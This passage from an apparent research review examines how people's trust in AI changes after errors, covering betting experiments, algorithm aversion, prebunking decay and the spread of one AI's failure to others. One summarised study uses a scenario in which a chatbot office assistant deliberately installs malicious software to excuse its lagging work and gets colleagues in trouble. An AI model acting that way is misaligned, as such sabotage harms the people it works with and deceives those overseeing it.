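A more important limitation of these experiments than their size is that the language model in the trivia experiment went back to answering correctly after its error, so participants who relaxed were right to do so. The result shows how quickly people trust a system again once it is answering correctly, but not whether they would have relaxed as quickly if the model had kept making mistakes they couldn't spot.

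### Confident errors and a betting game

Recovery was much slower when a system had been wrong several times in a row while displaying high confidence. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied this with a simulated question-answering system. For each of 60 questions, participants saw the system's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision, and found out whether they had won. The questions had fictional premises because some people in trials with real questions had looked up the answers.

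Normally the system was right 70% of the time, and its confidence was generally higher for right answers (45% to 85%) than for wrong ones (20% to 55%). One group saw only normal questions. Another saw ten normal questions, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 normal questions. The first group bet about 7 cents on average, and the second about 5 cents. Participants who had seen the confident errors also became worse at telling when the system was right, with 78% of their decisions correct compared with 89%.

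The researchers then varied the number of confident errors. The table shows average bets and the share of correct decisions up to question 40 and from question 41 to the end.

| Confident errors | Bet, up to question 40 | Bet, after question 40 | Correct decisions, up to question 40 | Correct decisions, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
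| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

After five or more errors, people's decisions improved again as the game went on, but their bets hardly changed. This is evidence against the view that the lesson fades, at least within a session. A single confident error had no statistically significant effect on bets, so the kind of one-off failure that most people remember produced little caution that could fade.

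Counting may also explain why the effect persisted. Under the normal settings, about a quarter of the answers had a confidence above 70%, and all of those were right. A participant would typically have seen two or three of these confident answers in the first ten questions, then five that were wrong, then about twelve more that were right. By the end, roughly three in four of the confident answers this participant had seen were right, compared with all of them for someone in the comparison group. A lower bet was a reasonable response to that history, even though it cost money once the system had gone back to normal. The bets also measure trust imperfectly, because participants bet on their own decisions. Someone who was sure that the system was wrong could have bet the full 10 cents.

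The game took less than seven minutes on average, so it can't show whether such caution would last until the next day. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that people often use real systems in bursts, and that the gaps might dampen strong feelings of trust or mistrust. Participants also learned after every question whether the AI had been right, so no error went unnoticed.

### A month of repeated use

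Studies that follow people for weeks are closer to ordinary use. For *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) recruited 105 people to judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, in three sessions over four weeks. Of these, 67 completed the study and passed its attention checks. They first judged four items alone, then discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a model now several generations old, and finally judged new items alone.

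The researchers compared what each participant wrote in the first and last sessions about what the AI had taught them and how they had reacted to it. They classified 14 of the 67 participants (21%) as having moved from judging for themselves to passively accepting the AI's guidance. Another 18 began as sceptics and came to trust it, while 8 became more critical. The remaining 27 mostly stayed as they were. In total, 32 people became more accepting or trusting of the AI, four times as many as became more critical.

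The conversations changed in the same direction. The share of people's messages that expressed agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% to 28.5%. But people kept questioning it. Questions such as "are you sure" appeared in 12.8% of messages in the first session and 15.6% in the last.

The classification is questionable. The researchers use the same participant as an example of both growing dependence and growing scepticism. The participant described being "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the facts. That remark could support either reading, since someone who notices their own passivity may be about to change it.

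The study's best-known result is that participants' accuracy on new items just after using the chatbot was 15.3 percentage points lower in the last session than in the first. *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, an MIT article by Conner-Simons, describes this as a decline from before the study started, but both measurements were taken after participants had used the AI. Accuracy at the start of a session, before any help, fell by 6.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Rani and colleagues say tiredness may explain part of the larger drop. The study had no group that did the same task without AI, so they can't rule out that people would have got worse anyway.

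None of this tests the effect of a visible failure. Before the study began, the researchers removed the six of 55 news items that their system had misclassified, so participants seldom, if ever, had reason to doubt the AI. The drift they observed is the one expected from learned carelessness when nothing goes wrong. If participants had noticed an error in the second week, the drift might have stopped, slowed for a few days or continued unchanged.

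Steady use may also change people's habits for reasons other than the AI's record of right answers. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week experiment in which 1,364 people discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or with none. People generally preferred to take such questions to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the flattering group than in the neutral group. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks, whereas learned carelessness would build up gradually. It was associated mainly with feeling understood by the AI, and increased certainty did not explain it. People who return to a chatbot because they feel understood may keep returning after it gets a fact wrong, even if they have correctly lowered their estimate of how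 often it is right.

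## The view that people overreact and reject good advice

People can also overreact to a failure, as the bookkeeper would if she went back to typing in every total by hand. The best-known evidence of this comes from forecasting experiments in which a statistical formula made the mistakes. These experiments were done long before most people had used a chatbot.

### Betting on the worse forecaster

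Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) open *Algorithm Aversion* with a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and gets to work twenty minutes late. They suggest that most drivers would think little of this, but that many would hesitate to use a satnav again if it had made the same mistake. They tested the idea in five studies in which people bet on either a human forecaster or a statistical model.

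In the first study, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They saw the test scores, interview ratings, work experience and other details of real past applicants, and predicted how well each had done compared with classmates, as a percentile. A model based on the records of hundreds of students also predicted each applicant's percentile. In an unpaid practice round, a quarter of the participants made 15 forecasts and learned the right answers. Another quarter saw the model's forecasts with the right answers, another group did both, and the rest skipped the round.

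Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more applicants, earning $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the correct answer. The choice applied to all ten, so nobody could use the model for only some of them.

The model's forecasts were worth $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own. But people who had seen the model's forecasts chose it less often than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. Seeing errors in their own forecasts did not significantly reduce people's reliance on themselves. In another study, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. Seeing the model's errors still made them less likely to choose it, so pride in one's own judgment can't be the whole explanation.

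Two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 people, used an easier task, ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers. People's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model's forecasts still made people less likely to choose it, but the effect was much weaker. Converted to correlations, where 0 means no effect, the published test results are about 0.38 in the first admissions study and 0.12 and 0.15 in the airline studies.

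One likely reason is that the model's advantage was easier to see in the airline studies, where it missed by about four ranks on average and participants missed by about eight. In the admissions task, it missed by 23 percentiles and participants by 27, a difference that is hard to notice in 15 tries. The airline studies also differed in other ways. For example, people bet on a single forecast. Still, people seem most averse to a machine when it is only slightly better than they are, which is also when rejecting it reduces their accuracy least.

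### Why a machine's error might count for more

A common explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect and so judge a machine's error more harshly than a person's. Expectations were too high in the larger airline study, where participants who had seen no forecasts guessed that the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when the true figure was six. It was therefore reasonable for people to lose confidence after seeing the results.

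But participants had also overestimated themselves. They expected to get about 17 states exactly right, and people actually managed about two. Seeing the results roughly halved both estimates, to 15 for the model and 8 for themselves, so they still expected the model to do much better. Even among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be perfect, 55% of those who had seen its forecasts bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that beliefs about perfection do not fully explain the aversion. They propose that people learn more readily from a model's mistakes than from a person's, which describes the pattern well but does not explain why it occurs.

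Beliefs about improvement might help explain this reaction. Participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and getting better with practice. A review of research on medical AI, *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, cites two studies in which patients saw a similar difference between doctors and AI systems, which made trust in the AI harder to repair. The belief is correct for a fixed formula, but it was a poor reason to bet on a person in these experiments because participants got no feedback during the paid forecasts and had little chance to improve. It is less true of a chatbot, whose developer can correct an error or replace the model.

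People seem to tolerate some mistakes. According to the University at Buffalo's *Building trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), researchers gave more than 300 working adults scenarios in which they relied on AI for a decision at work. Participants tended to forgive small errors, especially when the scenario described the AI as highly competent, but a major error sharply reduced trust regardless of the description. Their tolerance of small errors suggests that they did not demand perfection, although people may be more forgiving of an error they only imagine than of one they have to deal with.

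### People who prefer the algorithm

Other experiments found that people prefer advice from a machine. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to make an estimate, showed them advice and let them revise their estimate. They measured the "weight on advice", which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between the advice and the first estimate. If someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, sees an estimate of 163 and changes the guess to 152, they have moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, a weight on advice of 45%.

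All 202 participants in the photograph experiment received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the correct answer. Those who thought it came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 45%, compared with 30% among those who thought it came from other people. The algorithm also had more influence when people predicted the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and how attractive one stranger would find another (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

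The main difference from the 2015 experiments is that these participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Before seeing any forecasts, participants in the 2015 studies had also either favoured the model or been about evenly split. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, since people often start out preferring the algorithm and seeing its errors reduces that preference. Algorithm aversion is then a reaction to experience, although many later papers cite the 2015 work as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms. *In Praise of Computation*, a survey-based study, found that people were about equally divided between a human and an algorithm across a range of simple choices, and that many but not all moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it.

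Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone past forecasts. When the alternative was another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, but when it was their own judgment, only 66% did. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore confidence in one's own judgment. The same confidence may explain why 70 US national security professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from people. They forecast less accurately than members of the public who had received an algorithm's advice.

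People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still rely on it too little. In another experiment with 671 people, one group received a single person's guess and the other received an algorithm's average of 314 people's guesses. The average deserved nearly full weight because it drew on far more information than one participant had, but people gave it only 34%, compared with 24% for the single guess.

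There is also some evidence that the preference can persist after people see errors. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Dijkstra in which people kept agreeing with an "expert system", an early kind of AI built from hand-written rules, after seeing it make mistakes. People may also reject algorithms partly because they have to accept or refuse the advice as a whole. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies in which people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Chatbot users can nearly always modify what they get, by editing a draft or keeping only one paragraph.

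### Bidding for a tool that makes mistakes

A more recent experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), measured how much each additional error reduced people's reliance on a generative AI tool. The 577 participants, all US adults, watched the tool attempt ten diagrams of the kind used in project plans. For each one, they saw a sketch of the intended diagram and a prompt written by another person, predicted whether the tool would succeed, and then saw the result. They earned 10 cents for each correct prediction. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten diagrams. For half of the participants, the errors fell on the simplest diagrams, such as three boxes in a row, and for the other half, on the most complex.

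Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on a series of new diagrams. After each bid, the computer drew a random price. If the bid was at least as high as the price, the participant paid the price, wrote a prompt and earned 50 cents if the tool drew the right diagram. If the bid was lower, the participant paid nothing and did not use the tool.

Under these rules, people do best by bidding what a try is worth to them, because the bid determines whether they buy but not how much they pay. Suppose someone thinks a try is worth 30 cents. If they bid 40, they may have to pay 35, and if they bid 20, they may miss buying it at 25. Participants did not see the results of their own prompts until the end, so their bids reflected the ten demonstrations and whatever they already believed about AI.

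The table compares the average bids with what a try would be worth to someone who was indifferent to risk and expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate. For example, a 90% chance of 50 cents would be worth 45 cents to that person.

| Errors in ten diagrams | Value of a try | Average bid | Bid as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45¢ | 27¢ | 60% |
| 3 | 35¢ | 24¢ | 69% |
| 5 | 25¢ | 21¢ | 84% |

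More errors lowered the bids, and both steps were statistically significant. But four additional errors reduced the value of a try by 20 cents and the average bid by only 6 cents. If people overreacted to each error they saw, the bids should have fallen faster than the value.

All three groups still bid less than a try was worth by this calculation, and bids were lowest relative to that worth when the tool had failed only once. Defenders of the aversion view could argue that a single error was enough to cause most of the underbidding. The experiment can't test this, because every participant saw at least one error. It also offered no human alternative, so it can't show whether people would have forgiven a person more easily.

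Two things other than aversion could have lowered the bids. Participants had to write the prompt themselves, which takes effort and might go wrong. If they expected their own prompts to work only 60% as often as the ones in the demonstration, they should have bid 27, 21 and 15 cents. That fits the first group, but the other two groups bid more than this. Participants may also have disliked risk. That would explain low bids in general, but not why bids fell so slowly as the chance of success dropped. A 50% chance is riskier than a 90% chance, so it should have put cautious people off more.

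Existing beliefs about AI better explain the slow fall. Someone who first expected half of all attempts to succeed, and gave that expectation as much weight as the ten demonstrations, would estimate the tool's success rate at 70%, 60% or 50%. Those chances are worth 35, 30 and 25 cents, a drop of 10 cents instead of 20. So at least part of the apparent underreaction may be sensible caution about judging the tool from only ten diagrams.

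Anthis and colleagues expected the AI's errors to do more harm on diagrams that people find easy, because failing at something simple is more surprising. Participants who saw errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who saw errors on hard diagrams bid 25 cents, a difference that was not statistically significant. Easy errors did reduce people's stated expectations of AI's usefulness slightly more. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI also bid significantly less after five easy errors than after five hard ones.

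### Do people forgive AI less?

Comparing reactions to the same error by an AI and a person tests the aversion view more directly. OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a company's summary of academic research, describes two experiments in which an AI or a human expert advised people on the weight or attractiveness of someone in a picture. The advisor gave several accurate estimates, then made an obvious error and, in most versions, apologised. After an error and apology, how much people relied on the advice fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human expert, on a scale where 1 means adopting the advice completely. Their stated confidence in the two advisors did not differ in this way.

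This is the clearest sign that people forgive AI less, but the figures measure only how far reliance fell, not its final level. Logg and colleagues found that, before seeing any errors, people making the same kind of weight estimate relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from other people. If these participants did too, their reliance on the AI started higher, and they could have ended up relying on the two advisors about equally.

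On other measures, people don't react worse to AI than to humans. In *Why human mistakes hurt more?*, Qin, Zhou and Zhong compared the emotional reactions of 250 people and found that human errors provoked stronger negative feelings than AI errors, whether the error was serious or minor. The results needn't conflict, since a person can be angrier with a careless colleague than with a faulty tool and still go back to the colleague for advice. People also seem to punish unfairness, which is different from error, equally in humans and machines. In *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm*, Dolan (2026) reports experiments with more than 6,000 participants, who gave up their own money to punish unfair machines as often as unfair humans.

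The message an AI system displays after an error also affects how people respond. In the picture experiments, a simple apology did not significantly restore reliance. On the weight estimates, an apology that cited outside causes, such as a lack of similar images in the data, worked better than one that cited the tool's own limits. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* found the reverse for online medical consultations, where trust recovered slightly more when the apology attributed the error to the AI itself (an average of 3.99 against 3.77).

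TU Dortmund reported a 2026 experiment in which 261 people interacted with a conversational AI agent after a simulated failure. Explanations of how the system had worked restored stated trust about as well as human-like responses such as apologies, but significantly more people kept using the agent after an explanation.

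## How long does built-up resistance last?

An hour-long experiment can't show whether people are still careful a month later. Prebunking researchers have taught people about a kind of misinformation and tested them days or weeks afterwards. Their results are the best available guide to how quickly such a lesson wears off, although the lessons were about misleading messages, not AI.

Maertens and colleagues took the largest set of measurements, in five experiments with 11,759 people in the United States. They registered their predictions before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result later. The lesson was a text in one experiment, a game in another and a short video in the other three. Effect sizes are given as *d*, the difference between the average scores of people who had the lesson and people who did not, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how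 widely individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.74 means that about 77% of people who had the lesson score above the average of those who did not. The figure is 61% for a *d* of 0.28 and 50% for no effect.

### A text about climate science

In the first experiment, 1,825 people either sorted words or read a text that stated the scientific consensus on global warming and prepared them for misinformation about it, such as false petitions. They saw a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree either the same day, about 8 days later or about 29 days later. They then estimated what percentage of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change (the correct answer is 97%). Each person took this final test only once, so nobody could improve through practice.

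When the petition came straight away, the average estimate rose from 84.7% to 92.1% among people who had read the text and fell from 84.3% to 79.5% among those who had only sorted words. The effect was 0.74, compared with 0.38 after 8 days and 0.28 after 29 days. By day 29, the gap between the groups had shrunk from about 12 percentage points to about 5.

About half of the effect disappeared in the first eight days, and the loss then slowed. If the effect had kept halving at the same rate, it would have been about 0.07 by day 29. Maertens and colleagues compare this slowing loss to forgetting, which is fastest soon after learning. An older meta-analysis by Banas and Rains (2010) found instead that resistance held up over moderate delays and decayed after about two weeks. Pfau, Compton and colleagues studied counterarguing, the arguments people produce against an attack, and found that it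 neither rose nor fell in the days after an inoculation message. Some theorists had expected resistance to grow during those days as the message sank in.

The 29-day figure is less certain than the others. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.47, and a second statistical method gave only weak evidence that any effect remained. Almost half the people due for testing then had dropped out. The text also stated the consensus, which probably explains why readers' estimates rose above their starting point instead of holding steady. Some of the lasting effect may therefore have been memory of that one fact.

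### A game about fake news

The second experiment used *Bad News*, an online game in which players run a fake news operation on a simulated Twitter and learn six common misinformation techniques. The 674 participants rated the reliability of social media posts, some of which used these techniques. Immediately after the game, players rated the misleading posts as much less reliable than the comparison group did (an effect of 0.78). After nine days the effect was 0.24 and no longer statistically significant, and it was not significant after 29 days either.

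The game may still have been working after nine days. The groups averaged 135 people instead of the planned 220, and the result is compatible with any effect from zero to 0.50. The effect of 0.24 is also close to the climate text's effect after a month, which was statistically significant partly because that experiment was larger.

Maertens, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2022), in *Reports on Task WP2.2 (inoculation and diffusion)*, studied a similar 15-minute game about vaccine misinformation and tested each player once, on a randomly chosen day in the following month. The effect averaged 0.76 over the first ten days, then about 0.3 for the rest of the month, when it was not significant. The study had 3,805 participants, but the published statistics imply that the comparison for the first ten days included fewer than 50 of them, and the confidence interval for that estimate runs from 0.04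 to 1.47. The result is consistent with an early drop but doesn't show how large it was.

### Half a minute of video

The other three experiments used a video that teaches people to notice when a post uses emotional language to manipulate them. A 30-second version worked about as well as one lasting nearly two minutes. Afterwards, participants rated how manipulative they found ten posts, each shown at random in a manipulative or a neutral version. Their score was how much higher they rated the manipulative versions than the neutral ones.

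In the last of these experiments, 5,703 people took the test immediately after the video, and the effect was 0.30. Among the 2,220 who completed all three sessions, it was still 0.23 after 29 days without any reminder, or 78% of the original. That percentage is only a rough guide, because most of the people tested immediately after the video had left the study by the later test.

Maertens and colleagues write in their abstract that video remained effective for a month, but in their discussion they write that its effect lost significance within two weeks unless people got a booster. An immediate test probably explains the apparent conflict. Everyone in the last experiment took one, whereas the first video experiment tested a separate group on each date so that nobody was tested twice. The researchers count an early test as a kind of booster.

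In *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test* (2024), Capewell, Maertens and colleagues found that the effect of a video after 48 hours was 0.42 among people who had also rated posts immediately after watching it, but 0.01 among people who took their first test at 48 hours. A second experiment, with a game, gave very similar results and suggested that the immediate test works by strengthening people's memory of the lesson. *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2021) reported that the effect of *Bad News* remained stable for at least three months when researchers tested people regularly, but was no longer significant after two months when they did not.

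The effect of the same kind of lesson can therefore last for less than two days or for three months, depending on whether people practise it. The climate text, however, still had some effect after a month without practice. Maertens and colleagues suggest that a specific claim is easier to recognise than a general technique, and that a lesson about it is easier to remember.

| Format | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
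|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video, last experiment | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

### Remembering the lesson or feeling threatened

Maertens and colleagues compared three explanations for why resistance fades. In the motivation model, which builds on McGuire's idea of threat, resistance fades as people become less motivated to defend themselves. In the memory model, it fades as people forget what they learned. In the combined model, motivated people take in and remember more of the lesson, but memory then largely determines how long their resistance lasts.

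The researchers tested people's memory with a quiz on the lesson and measured motivation by having them rate statements about, for example, whether thinking about misinformation motivated them to resist it. The results favoured the combined model, with memory as the stronger predictor. Memory predicted resistance in all three formats. After the game, motivation was linked to how much people remembered but had no significant direct effect on how they rated posts. Memory's stronger result is more striking because the quiz questions were less consistent with one another than the motivation statements, which would normally make the quiz a worse predictor.

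By day 29, people who had read the climate text were no more motivated to resist misinformation than people who had sorted words, yet they still gave more accurate estimates. So some resistance can remain after any extra motivation has gone. Banas and Rains had also found no significant increase in resistance when people felt more threatened.

But a link between memory and resistance doesn't prove that one causes the other. People who pay close attention may score well on the quiz and also be good at spotting manipulation, with or without a lesson. Boosters provide a better test because the researchers assigned them at random.

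### Which boosters worked

In the last video experiment, participants watched a second video about nine days after the first. One group saw the original again. Another saw a "threat" video, which had emotional music and warnings about manipulation but didn't explain how manipulation works. A third saw a "memory" video, which repeated the explanation without the music and warnings, and a fourth saw an unrelated video. After 29 days, the effect was 0.44 with the memory video, 0.26 with the threat video, 0.25 with the repeated original and 0.23 with the unrelated video.

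The memory video was the only booster that made a clear difference, and it left people better at the task than the average participant had been on the first day. But the experiment is not a fair test of motivation, because the threat video failed to make people more motivated. John Banas, who reviewed the paper for the journal, doubted that the threat video could have worked. He argues in the published *Peer Review File* that threat gets people to start thinking about how to resist, and that they then need content to think about.

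The repeat video improved people's scores on the memory quiz slightly more than the memory video did (0.33 against 0.27), but they were hardly any better at judging posts than people who had seen no booster. If remembering the lesson were enough, the two videos should have worked about equally well.

The other formats show the same gap between remembering and resisting. Reading the climate text twice greatly improved people's memory of it compared with reading it once (0.74), but the gain in resistance was much smaller (0.19) and not significant. A five-minute version of *Bad News*, in which players chose three techniques to revise, improved their memory but had no significant effect on their ratings of posts after 29 days. Maertens and colleagues conclude that boosters consistently helped to restore the effects. That seems too generous, because the boosters consistently restored only memory.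 People who recall that a video mentioned fear and outrage may still not notice them in a post.

The evidence for boosters is stronger for the vaccine game. Only the group that played it again after ten days showed a significant effect later in the month. The estimated effect for days 21 to 30 was 1.13, larger than the game's effect soon after playing, but the confidence interval (0.34 to 1.93) is too wide to take that estimate literally.

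### Claims of longer protection

The American Psychological Association (APA), in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes that prebunking remains effective for at least a week, and for three months or more with brief reminders. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, a more recent field study from 2026, tested a 19-second video about emotional manipulation, shown as an Instagram advertisement in the United Kingdom. In a poll over the following days, 59.6% of people who had watched it recognised the manipulation in a made-up headline, compared with 38.2% of a control group. Five months later the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%, so the gap was as large as before.

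A 19-second advertisement with no reminders probably did not avoid the decay seen in every randomised experiment. The study was not fully randomised. Its treatment group was users who had watched at least half of the video, about 12% of those it reached, and fewer than 1% of them answered the poll. People who choose to watch a video about manipulation may already be better at spotting it, and any existing difference would still be there five months later. The second poll probably reached different people from the first, and each poll had one question with two possible answers.

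One reviewer of the five experiments thought it unfair to call an effect lasting a month "long-term" or to keep using the vaccine metaphor, because childhood vaccinations work for years. Maertens and colleagues replied that memory researchers use "long-term" for anything longer than a few seconds, and that "inoculation" refers to the procedure regardless of its results. But they added a statement that psychological inoculation generally protects people less than a vaccine does and wears off sooner. They also received funding from Google's Jigsaw unit, which has run prebunking campaigns, and some Jigsaw staff are co-authors.

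A second reviewer pointed out that truthful posts can contain manipulative language, so spotting manipulation is different from spotting falsehood. People may also spot manipulation without changing what they do. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) reported null results from field studies of what people share online. The decay figures, however precise, may not measure whether a lesson changes behaviour.

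### What this suggests about AI failures

Any conclusion about AI failures is an inference, because the prebunking studies tested a different task. Researchers prompted participants to rate posts or estimate a percentage, while a chatbot user has to decide without prompting whether an answer is worth checking.

A news story about an AI failure probably has a shorter effect than these lessons. The West Midlands story gave readers no way to recognise the next invented fact, much like the threat video, which warned people without explaining anything and added almost nothing to their resistance. Readers also aren't tested after finishing the article, so they are more like Capewell's untested viewers, who showed no effect after two days.

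Passing the story on may not help much either. In the vaccine experiment, players wrote messages to protect people who had not played the game. These messages often mentioned what the players had learned about, such as emotional stories and conspiracy theories. When the recipients wrote their own messages, those details were gone and mostly general advice remained, such as to check sources. Neither set of messages had a significant effect on readers. A story about a chatbot's mistake could similarly lose its details after a retelling or two, leaving only "AI makes things up".

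A costly first-hand failure may be easier to remember. Moffatt spent more than a year disputing the chatbot's error, first with the airline and then before a tribunal, and each explanation was a chance to go over what had gone wrong. Losing money probably also made the error memorable. But if the prebunking results are a guide, the shock matters less than what the person learns from it, and someone who lost the same amount without finding out why the answer was wrong would have little to remember beyond the loss.

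Further failures could act as boosters if people notice them. A user who asks ten questions a day and notices one wrong answer in every hundred would get a reminder every ten days, about the same interval that Maertens and colleagues used. At three questions a week, the reminders would come about eight months apart, and the user may have forgotten the lesson by then. A failure alone also reminds people of the danger without repeating the explanation, which was the part that helped in the video experiment.

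Checking answers is also a form of practice, so people who start checking after a failure might remember the lesson for longer. But they would learn much less from this practice than people did in the experiments. On average, half of the posts that people rated after the video were manipulative, which gave them plenty of examples to learn from. Someone who checks a mostly reliable chatbot will find few errors, and learned carelessness may weaken the habit of checking before the practice can help.

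A direct measurement of people's caution towards AI a week or more after a failure would be better evidence. The betting game lasted only minutes, and the four-week study by Rani and colleagues was not about failures. In the closest measurement, people returned to a simulated control task after a week, and the differences in trust from their training disappeared. This suggests that a week's gap and some fresh experience of the system can erase what people feel about a failure, but it doesn't show whether someone who had learned a specific way of checking would still use it.

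The climate text was the only lesson whose effect clearly lasted through a month without practice. It was also the narrowest lesson, since it defended the same claim that the petition later attacked. This suggests that the specific parts of a lesson are likely to last. An AI failure may likewise leave people with a lasting memory of one particular mistake.

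## Does a lesson about one failure carry over to others?

Remembering one mistake helps people later only if they apply it to something new. Someone who remembers that Air Canada's chatbot gave a wrong answer about bereavement fares could become warier of another company's chatbot, of Air Canada's chatbot when it answers a question about baggage, or of other kinds of error, such as a flight that doesn't exist. A lesson can carry over to other systems, tasks and types of error, and researchers have mostly studied these in separate experiments.

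### From one system to another

News of one algorithm's failure makes people expect other algorithms to fail too. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2022) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people. Each participant read about a failure by either an algorithm or a person, usually in a public service, and then said how likely a similar failure was elsewhere.

One study used the real case of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and received 56 hours of home care a week from the state of Arkansas. In 2016 a recalculation cut this to 32 hours without explanation. The 205 participants read almost identical articles about the case, which attributed the cut to either an algorithm or a person. They then rated how likely it was that an algorithm (or a person) working for the state of Kentucky would make wrong calculations, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average was 5.32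 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Technical knowledge didn't seem to reduce this difference. Among 202 people who had trained or worked in computing or high technology, the averages for a similar case were 5.30 and 4.78.

Longoni and colleagues call the difference "algorithmic transference." They argue that people see algorithms the way they tend to see members of a group they don't belong to, as all alike. In a study of 502 people, participants saw more similarity among algorithms that calculate benefits than among people who do the same work (5.60 against 4.46 out of 7). Statistically, perceived similarity accounted for about 70% of the gap in expected failures.

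Every group in these studies read about a failure, so participants might have rated the second algorithm worse because they already had a low opinion of algorithms. A further experiment with 403 people makes this less likely. Some participants read that states used different contractors, so their algorithms had very little in common. This lowered the expected chance of failure from 5.28 to 4.64, which was not significantly different from the 4.45 for a person. A general dislike of algorithms should have kept the expected chance of failure high despite that information. But these participants also read that it would be hard to group the algorithms together, which comes close to telling them not to generalise.

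Longoni and colleagues suggest that people may be wrong to generalise from one government AI system's failure to others, since agencies buy from various companies or build their own systems. That argument is weaker for chatbots, because many companies build theirs on the same few language models, so one chatbot's mistake is some evidence about the others.

People also generalised more between algorithms than between people or brands. In a study of 299 people, participants rated the chance of a repeat at 5.14 when both failures involved algorithms, 4.46 when they involved people and 4.21 when they involved brands. Readers of the Air Canada story may therefore have become more doubtful about chatbots than about airlines.

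People expected an algorithm to be less likely to fail when it only assisted a person who made the final decision (4.30) than when it worked alone (5.39). Human oversight may protect less than they expected, because some operators in the Berlin experiments followed a wrong diagnosis even after checking it.

### Judging all AIs by the acts of one

Moral judgments of one assistant also spread to others. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) asked 720 people to read about a chatbot or human office assistant. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and its colleagues got into trouble. In the other, it followed standard procedure. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely such assistants in general were to act immorally. Reading about the malicious download raised the average rating from 2.74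 to 3.93 for chatbot assistants and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human ones, and the two increases did not differ significantly.

The second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs and humans in general. When Ezal was an AI, reading about its sabotage raised the rating for all AIs from 2.51 to 3.61. When Ezal was human, the rating for all humans hardly changed (4.05 to 4.15). Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people think of AIs as more alike than humans are.

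"Double standard" seems too strong a term. Even after reading about the sabotage, participants rated AIs as less likely to act immorally than humans. They had also known far more people than AI systems, so one new story should change their view of AIs more. The story was about malice, whereas the failures most chatbot users encounter are mistakes, and people might generalise differently from the two.

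First-hand experience doesn't always spread this far. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 220 people in April 2023, when many had little or no experience of chatbots. A short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 made people less afraid of it and more realistic about what it could do. They also became less afraid of AI in familiar areas such as medicine, but not in more abstract ones, and their hopes for AI's effect on society did not change. The conversation was mostly pleasant, so the result is compatible with those of Longoni and Manoli if bad impressions of one AI carry over to others more than good ones do. None of these experiments compared the two directly.

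### From one task to another

What people can infer from a failure about other tasks depends on the pattern of a system's abilities, which researchers often call a "jagged frontier". AI systems sometimes fail at things people find easy and succeed at things people find hard. For example, early versions of ChatGPT passed a business school exam but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024, *Human Learning about AI*).

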